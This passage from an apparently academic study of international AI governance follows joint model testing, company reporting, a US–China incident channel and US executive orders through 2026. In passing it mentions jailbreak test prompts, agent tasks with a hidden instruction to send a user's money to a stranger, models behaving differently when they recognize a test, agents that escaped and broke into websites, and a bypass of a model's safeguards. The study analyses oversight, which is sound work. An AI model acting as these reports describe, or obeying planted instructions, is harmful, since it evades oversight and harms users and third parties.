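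Three cases are also too few for the number of conditions in the table. With five substitutes, shocks and differences of power, several combinations fit the results equally well. Anyone rating the link between tasks already knows which regime grew, and may rate the link as stronger for that reason. Writers on AI also tend to study institutions that survived and became well known. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), for example, draws its lessons from bodies such as the IAEA, the FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such studies rarely cover the many technical bodies that Schmitter expected to carry on unchanged, so they will make growth look more common than it is.

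Peer evaluation without a treaty can turn into verification with a real penalty, as the FATF's did. Voluntary reporting can also go on for forty years without reaching the next level, even with nearly universal membership. The cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often either happens. Comparisons within a single regime are better evidence than comparisons between regimes, because more stays the same. Turkey belonged to the FATF before and after the 1996 warning, under the same recommendations, and changed its law only once the warning had attached a penalty to delay. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety revised their reviews after Fukushima but added no penalty, and in 2026 about one party in eight still sent no report.

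## Joint evaluation of AI models

Governments began testing AI models together in 2024, under an agreement between Britain and the United States. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on 1 April for their countries' new AI safety institutes. The institutes would align their methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore exchanging staff. The memorandum imposed no obligations on developers, and either government could withdraw.

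The two institutes soon went beyond it. In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute announced that they had jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and in December they published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1. These evaluations much resembled outside verification, since two governments were examining commercial products before the public could use them, but they fell short of it because the companies gave the testers access voluntarily and could have stopped at any time.

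The Network also dates from November 2024, when its members met in San Francisco. They are government institutes or offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Early on, they mainly tested models together.

### The joint tests

The members started with a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, which tested the model's academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text it was given.

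A larger test, covering ten languages, followed in 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how Singapore's institute tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in languages ranging from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. With help from the other institutes, it assembled more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and institute staff graded the answers in the languages they knew. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

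On average, the human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaking. The institutes mainly wanted to learn about their methods, and the disagreements between graders were more useful for that than these results. The AI grader and the human graders differed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin.

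The most common reason the AI grader and the human grader disagreed was that an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model suggested consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, and the human grader rejected it.

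Other differences came from law and custom. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing there, because Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, though it has years left in Britain. Answers in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite in those languages. Ten institutes could therefore follow the same instructions and still measure slightly different things.

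The members used these lessons in a third exercise, which tested AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. According to the European Commission, the Network published the results to accompany its meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led on cybersecurity. Singapore's part used about 160 tasks in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent failed if it did any part of the harm or refused an innocent task.

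The language test had shown that a single AI grader was not dependable, so the institutes now used two. They also translated the instructions for the agents and the graders into the language of each task to see whether that affected the results. The human graders recorded whether an agent mixed up languages, invented facts or contradicted itself. France and South Korea ran variations of their own. Here one round of cooperation did create the need for changes in the next, which Seah and colleagues list as lessons from the earlier exercise.

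Some members have continued joint testing in smaller groups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. They agreed on the agent's main features beforehand. The United States is not listed as a participant in the language test or the agent test, although its institute helped lead the pilot.

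Members had unequal control over the exercises. For the agent test, Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks, translated material into Kiswahili and graded the answers, and its staff are among the report's co-authors. But nothing in the record shows Kenya running a model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. They distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, money and model access that a test needs. In twelve African projects they also examined, evaluators who could decide what to test but did not control these resources never became more than partly independent.

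The imbalance could lead to spillover, because a member that mostly grades other institutes' tests might think it gets an unfair share of the benefits and ask for a joint testing facility or common access to models. So far researchers such as Adan and colleagues have made this argument, while the guidance the Network published in 2026 deals with methods.

### A new name and a manual

The Network met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The UK became Network Coordinator to help shape that work.

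By then two leading members had removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. (It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) The centre is part of NIST, the US standards agency. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST explains that the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments that want different things from AI can still agree on how to run a benchmark, and limiting the Network to measurement probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

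The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the members published in February 2026. They agreed, for instance, that an evaluation should have a clear objective and that others should be able to repeat it. They also listed unsettled questions, and some members each took one. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about which details evaluators should publish or withhold, and France about what to prioritize when money is short. The AI Security Institute presented these papers in July, together with the Network's first full guidance.

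That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is a manual for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. Much of it concerns mistakes that make a score misleading. An evaluator who rewords prompts until a model does well, then reports the score on the same questions, will overstate the model's ability. The Network therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with 5, refine the prompts on 145 and keep 50 unseen for the reported score. The Network also advises evaluators to save full records of each run and to check whether models search online for the answers or behave differently when they recognize a test.

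The manual covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, mostly those that measure what a model can do. The members left out tests of agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards) and propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave. They also left out studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results.

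Some of these gaps exist because the members started with the kind of evaluation that new testers are likely to run first, and they plan to turn to agents next. The lack of guidance on interpreting results matters more, because a test result gives a government a reason to act only after somebody has decided how high a score is too high. Members can agree on every setting of a test and still disagree about whether the result should worry them. The manual also has little bearing on the agent incidents of summer 2026.

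The guidance mentions that a company running a model for an evaluator may supply a degraded version, and that the evaluator may not be able to tell. Better methods cannot solve this problem, but the Network recommends comparing the results with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations and investigating any large gap. This will catch accidental degradation, but it is much less useful against a developer that wants to mislead, because the evaluator has no right to inspect the model itself.

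Such a defect could create functional spillover towards outside verification. But members can tolerate the defect because the guidance is meant to help businesses and governments choose which AI systems to adopt, not to decide whether a dangerous model should be released. Where test results do have legal consequences, as in the European Union, the authority comes from domestic law.

Between 2024 and 2026, the Network's subjects widened from academic questions to fraud and cybersecurity, and its methods became more detailed, but its authority did not change. In Schmitter's scheme, this is spill-around. The Network also did not control access to unreleased models, the access that matters most for safety. That access came through voluntary arrangements between a few institutes and a few American companies, while the models named in the Network's joint tests were already available for download.

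### The dispute over AISI's access

In June 2026 those arrangements still seemed to suit Britain. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI had received Anthropic's Fable model before its release, as well as Mythos. But that month the US government temporarily restricted exports of both models.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time, and British officials worried about a protectionist turn among American developers. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the loss in a letter to a parliamentary committee, pointing out that AISI had just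 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American testers had examined them. The request had no publicly known legal force, but Anthropic appears to have complied. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's other reason, "Because they're American companies", and the official's claim that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must also have gone first in the spring, when AISI had early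 access to Mythos.

A British official confirmed the report the next day. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week arguing at the United Nations that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety. He wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", while President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

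The administration withdrew the request within about three weeks of the report. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. None of these accounts cites the 2024 memorandum or the Network as a reason for the reversal.

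Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Gemini is made by Google, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was unclear from his statement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

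This was a small spill-back. In 2024 the American and British institutes had tested new models side by side. In September 2026 the US government took first access for itself and decided when Britain could have access. AISI's only known loss was access to one model for about six weeks, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss. The recovery was partial because the White House can withdraw the restored permission and Britain gained no right to test.

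Hoffmann's distinction between economic matters and matters of security fits the episode. A model that can find weaknesses in software is a product, but early access to it gives a foreign government a possible means of attack. Sharing advice on benchmarks carries no such risk, and cooperation at that level survived. In 2026 the two institutes published a joint paper on analysing test records, which the Network's manual cites. As testing gets closer to the most capable unreleased models, it becomes more useful for oversight, but governments have more reason to keep it national.

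The failure could still have led to demands for stronger rules, as the gaps in the euro did, and Britain might have sought a binding agreement on access. Instead, Narayan argued in his speech that the country should develop more technology of its own, and he announced a task force to defend government systems. Some British politicians wanted stricter regulation of American developers. These are national remedies for a problem in an international arrangement. Burnham has proposed an international remedy, global principles that he wants to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He was already promoting them before the White House request became public, although AISI had by then missed Mythos 5.1.

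### Britain's agreement with Canada

The day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that they had announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. The two governments will develop security standards that each can recognise, and will identify where common international standards are needed. They will improve how they share information, including through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and will exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient. They will also hold regular exchanges about what frontier models can do, the risks and how to test for them, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

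The original agreement covered the science of AI safety, so adding standards and the sharing of sensitive reports widens its scope. The governments' authority has not changed. Neither has to test anything, and both still depend largely on the consent of foreign developers for evaluations before release. They will share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an alliance that is decades older than any AI agreement and already has rules for handling secrets, so that part of the partnership owes more to the alliance than to earlier cooperation on testing.

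Britain had made similar agreements earlier in the year. The UK AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute on 25 May and a joint statement with Germany on 30 June. Agreements between two governments are easier to extend than the Network, since nobody else has to approve the text.

### Applying the four questions

Three steps in this history can be tested for spillover. The return of AISI's access is not one of them, because it only restored an earlier position.

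| Step | Need created by the earlier agreement | Same bodies | Reuse of methods or text | Would a shock alone have produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the language test to the agent test | Clear: the grading was unreliable | Yes | Extensive | No |
| From the joint tests to the 2026 manual | Partial | Yes | Limited; an American draft supplied more | No |
| Renewal of the UK–Canada partnership | Weak | Yes | It builds on the 2024 agreement | Possibly |

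The agent test is the strongest candidate for spillover. The institutes found faults in their own work and corrected them together, and no accident or attack explains those particular corrections. But this spillover was limited to common methods, since the institutes responded to poor grading by improving how they graded.

The manual is only loosely connected to the three joint tests. It excludes safeguards and agents, the subjects of the language test and the agent test. Its advice to check AI graders against human judgement does match what the joint tests found, but much of the rest follows NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which the manual cites throughout. NIST also remarked that the February consensus reflected many of its centre's own efforts. A bargaining theorist would say that the most powerful member put its existing methods into the common text. Britain's work as coordinator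 is better evidence for the spillover account, because Britain promised more detailed guidance in February and the Network had completed it by July.

The shock of a summer of alarming incidents is a serious rival explanation for the Canadian partnership. The Cabinet Office places the renewal among several recent steps on AI security, including the Canadian prime minister's signature of the Call for Control in September, and all of these followed the incidents. But Britain had already made agreements with Australia and Germany before OpenAI reported its escaped agents in July, so the incidents may explain only why Britain and Canada renewed their agreement in October.

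## Reporting AI practices and incidents between states

Reporting is less demanding for developers than testing because they don't have to hand over a model. It should therefore survive disputes like the one that delayed the UK AI Security Institute's access to new American models. AI agreements cover two very different kinds of reporting. Under the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 governments started in 2023, companies publish answers about how they manage risk. Through the channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, the two governments would privately tell each other about incidents. Pressure for broader oversight could come from company reports that show readers how much they still do not know, or from an incident channel that fails when a government needs it.

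### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, but they had no way to tell whether anyone was following it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), they called on the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched the reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to its *Shaping trustworthy AI*. This was a small functional spillover, because the code could do little without some account of who applied it, and the governments that had adopted it asked for one. The framework fell short of the monitoring they had requested, since it relied on companies to describe their own practices.

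CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the questionnaire's seven areas as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication (ways to show that AI made an image or text), safety research and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name and encourages yearly updates. It warns that it does not review, screen or verify the reports before publication. Organisations that report may appear under a Hiroshima Process brand, but the brand does not certify that they comply with the code.

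By the end of November 2026 the list held 60 reports from 44 organisations, with 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Sixteen organisations had reported in both years, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list had no reports from Meta, xAI, Chinese developers or any organisation based in Britain or Italy, although both countries belong to the G7.

Participation seems to depend a good deal on which government is promoting the framework. Japan started the process, and nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japanese organisations. No French organisation reported that year, but France chaired the G7 in 2026, and ten of that year's 19 newcomers were French. More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to complete a new report, but only about 20 had one on the list six months later. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those still missing, though the OECD accepts reports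 at any time.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses the first 20 submissions and describes its insights as preliminary. Without verification, the OECD could compare only what organisations wrote about themselves, not what they did. The respondents also had little in common. In 2025, OpenAI answered the same questionnaire as Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school. Even honest answers from such different organisations could give a reader nothing to compare.

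The OECD tried to fix this in version 2.0, which it launched on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new questionnaire distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, which put AI systems to use, so that each answers the questions relevant to its role. According to the OECD (2026), it also takes account of AI agents and is simpler, mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms. As with the Network's joint tests, people running a common method found a fault in it and corrected it. The simpler form also brought in more participants, but mostly ones that matter little for frontier models. The 2026 newcomers included the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo, and only one newcomer, the Canadian firm Cohere, is known mainly for building large language models.

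Participants told the organisers that reporting had brought them several internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. These benefits help explain why the large developers came back for a second year, but they are a poor basis for political spillover. A company that reports to improve its own practices has no particular reason to demand that its rivals report too, or that anyone check the answers. So far the framework has gained participants and subjects but is still voluntary.

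### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that dialogue lapsed. The leaders agreed on a new one when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Gong's *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI* (2026). The first meeting took place during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. The two sides had also discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). The incident channel may therefore have grown out of talks already under way, which would be a mild form of spillover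 within the lowest level of oversight. But OpenAI disclosed its escaped agents between the May and September summits, which alone could have put incidents on the agenda.

After the September summit, the White House wrote that the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026". It wrote that they had also agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House text. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and uses a different name, but otherwise differs little.

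The White House announced that both leaders would use the name "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of eight points does not include this. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The name itself does no harm, but the channel will depend on both sides using "incident" in the same way, and neither has defined it.

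The announcement set no date for the channel to open and left unclear what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Stephen Wu, the investor who had asked whether the text defined an incident, told AFP he had in mind a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each would probably fall to a different department, which is why he also asked who would sit at each end of the channel (The Straits Times). The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, but it does not defend computer networks. According to the same Chinese document, the two militaries are working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication, so if an AI agent broke into a military network, officials might first have to decide which line to use.

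A channel between states also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. A channel needs officials who, like the staff of the IAEA's emergency system, have standing permission to answer before their leaders have settled on a position.

The nearest precedent for a channel that grew into something larger is the one between Washington and Moscow. The two governments opened a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which soon carried the notifications that arms control treaties required. These links made the treaties easier to operate but did not cause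 them. The treaties came out of long negotiations over missiles, which both sides would have wanted to limit anyway.

### Shenzhen and the understanding on military decisions

Before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Joint work on test methods would have moved them towards the second level of oversight. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

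Bessent disclosed the understanding on military decisions on CNBC the next day. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version allows a good deal that the first rules out, such as a drone choosing its own target during an operation that a general has approved. The account in Chinese state media was vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI always to remain under human control but does not mention the armed forces.

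Neither government put the understanding into a written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). They have not explained which operations count as major, how much a human must do, or how either side would monitor the other (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had long argued that regulation would help China win the race. He gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

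The incident channel is very unlikely to have caused the understanding. Two months after the September summit, there was no known record of its use, so it had not yet revealed a problem that needed solving. A more likely cause is an earlier agreement, made in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends that idea to other military operations. It also requires little of either government at this stage, because neither had claimed a right to let machines start wars.

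The dialogue has a slightly stronger claim to be spillover than the channel, because Bessent, who led the American side, put human judgement on the November agenda alongside model testing. That addition would count as spillover if officials had found in their talks on AI risk that they could not deal with incidents without also settling the role of AI in military command. This is quite plausible, since an army that acts on an AI's advice within seconds leaves no time for a telephone call, but nobody involved has publicly given it as the reason for the addition.

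The United States and China continued to compete over AI. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres whose computing power Chinese companies can rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said on his return that he would be content to sell China no chips at all.

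Neofunctionalists would hope that cooperation on one subject eases conflict over related ones. In November the two governments kept their talks on AI risk separate from chip policy, and the talks neither restrained that policy nor were stopped by it. Both leaders may accept the talks only on this condition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him leeway to approve such discussions. If Chan is right, the cooperation depends on a balance of power that either side could upset, and it might shrink if the Chinese companies caught up.

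### How reports could create a demand for more

Reporting can lead to broader oversight only if someone reads a report, finds it inadequate and wants a specific remedy. Missing reports are the easiest inadequacy to notice. Four large American developers publish Hiroshima reports, but Meta and xAI do not. If investors or customers came to rely on the reports, the companies that publish them would have a reason to ask for a requirement that covered all developers. A gap in the incident channel between governments would become apparent if one government learned from the press about an incident that the other had known about for weeks.

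Governments also need common categories before they can add up or compare reports. One government might define an incident by the damage done, another by the target, and a third by whether the AI system acted against its instructions. If an American agent copied public records from a Chinese ministry's website without permission, the first government would not count it as an incident, but the other two might. If two governments ran the channel on different definitions, they would soon be sending each other trivial notices or none at all. Triolo thought they would need a shared threshold, which would be a common method for deciding what to report.

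Readers cannot interpret even well-sorted reports unless they know how complete the reports are. Suppose that a country has 100 serious AI incidents in one year and its companies report 10 of them. The next year it has 60, and its companies report 30. Reports have tripled while incidents have fallen by 40 per cent. The country has become safer and more honest, but it would look worse to a foreign government that saw only the reports. To correct the error, someone outside the companies would have to estimate how many incidents go unreported, which requires access to records.

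The same need arises in a single crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in AFP's preview of the Shenzhen summit, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A message through the channel would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The recipient would want the developer's logs, the instructions given to the agents and perhaps an interview with the engineers. The strongest argument for functional spillover in AI reporting is that the channel exists to provide reassurance and cannot provide much without some form of outside verification.

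| What the reader lacks | What would supply it | Hiroshima reports | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from those who stay silent | A duty to report | Voluntary | A political promise, with no start date |
| Reports that can be compared | Common methods | Separate questions by role since 2026 | No public definition of an incident |
| Grounds for believing a report | Outside verification | None | None announced |
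| Somebody able to act on it | Power to restrict or stop a model | None | Each government within its own borders |

### Why the demand may not come

Every step in that argument assumes that someone notices the inadequacy, but the extent of under-reporting is hard to see. Outsiders know about the escaped agents of summer 2026 mostly because the companies disclosed them. If a company keeps an incident quiet, neither government has anything to complain about and the arrangement appears to work, much as the biological weapons reports continued for years while the Soviet programme was running. Some American and European laws now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, which would help, but governments have no such duty to each other.

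The US–China channel also leaves out other countries that AI incidents affect. According to AFP, the sites that OpenAI's agents broke into included an Australian government data portal. Australia belongs to the Network, which deals with testing methods, but not to the US–China channel, so no AI agreement at the time entitled it to hear about the break-in from the United States. A bilateral arrangement could in principle expand to include such countries, but its two members would gain little from that, and the countries left out can't propose it from within.

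Secrecy is a greater obstacle between rivals. A useful report of an AI break-in describes the software weakness the agent exploited, and until someone repairs that weakness, others could use the report to exploit it too. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly found software flaws to its government within 48 hours, and some American analysts suspect that state hackers benefit. An American official would therefore have good reason to send Beijing a late and vague notice, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about Washington. Such notices would do little to shorten the detection lag.

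Some reports also go to a body that cannot act on them. A reader who finds a worrying answer in a Hiroshima report can write to the company or a newspaper, but the OECD has no power to ask for a correction, and the G7 governments have made no commitments about how they will use the reports. An authority that can act on bad news has to explain why it does nothing, and it often asks for more information so that it can decide. The OECD is under no such pressure, so it can publish its next review, improve the questionnaire again and count new participants, which is roughly what Schmitter meant by encapsulation.

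### The scientists' letter

Some researchers have concluded that reporting will not improve without an institution. In October 2026, about 400 scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to set and enforce safety standards, including containment standards, which are rules for keeping a model inside the environment where its developer tests or runs it. They also wanted a registry of incidents under the same body. bdnews24 covered the letter alongside the White House accord of September.

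A registry would collect incidents from many countries in one form, which neither existing kind of reporting does. A channel passes on a message but keeps no common record, and the Hiroshima reports describe practices, so a company can have an exemplary report in a year when it had serious incidents. The registry's staff could see that the same failure had occurred in two laboratories a month apart, and countries such as Australia would have a place to look up incidents. The staff would also have their own interest in asking governments for better information.

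The letter is weak evidence of spillover. It followed the developers' disclosures that summer, which made containment an obvious demand, and scientists who had never heard of the Hiroshima Process could have written it. If running the framework had produced the demand, it would probably have come from the OECD's staff or the reporting companies and cited particular answers that they could not verify. The letter supports only the more limited point that people who study the problem think voluntary disclosure is not enough.

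Giving one body both the registry and enforcement powers could also reduce the number of reports. American aviation regulators had this problem in 1975, when they invited pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the regulators handed the programme to NASA, which removes names from the reports and has no power to punish anyone. Reports increased, and the programme still runs. An AI body could copy this arrangement by keeping its registry separate from its inspectors. But NASA's programme works alongside a regulator that can already inspect airlines and ground aircraft, and no international body has comparable powers over AI developers. A confidential registry set up before such powers exist might collect good information that governments remain free to ignore.

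## Testing and reporting inside one legal system

A government that finds voluntary reports inadequate can order companies to report, which no international body can do. The United States and the European Union each have a shared market and a common legal base. If voluntary testing creates pressure for stronger oversight anywhere, that pressure should be most likely to lead to law in these two places.

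### From testing agreements to an executive order

Since 2023 the US government has moved back and forth between voluntary commitments and legal requirements for AI companies. In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger (*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026) that officials recognised that year "that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". Under an executive order issued that October, the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to hand over safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defence.

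Buchanan's account, in which officials moved from pledges to a duty because they thought the pledges were inadequate, resembles functional spillover. But the duty came only three months after the pledges, so officials had probably expected the pledges to fall short from the start. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, Linklaters notes, and that ended the duty. This spill-back happened within one country and needed only the president's signature.

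The voluntary testing agreements survived the change of president. The Commerce Department's testing centre signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated them to suit the new administration, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions with weakened safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

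In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was alarmingly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

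An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The framework grew partly out of the testing agreements, which had shown that companies would hand over unreleased models and that civil servants could test them usefully. But the order did not put the testing centre in charge. The lead agencies only have to consult its parent body, NIST, through the Commerce Secretary, whom the drafters added after the May draft. If the centre had driven its own growth, it should have gained more authority. Instead, intelligence and cyber-defence agencies took the most important decision, and Mythos explains that better than anything the centre had done.

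### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw had exposed only a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

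The Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. It had sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

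The legal basis for applying export controls to use of a model over the internet is doubtful, because the model stays on the company's servers and the user never receives it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether such use amounts to a release of technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

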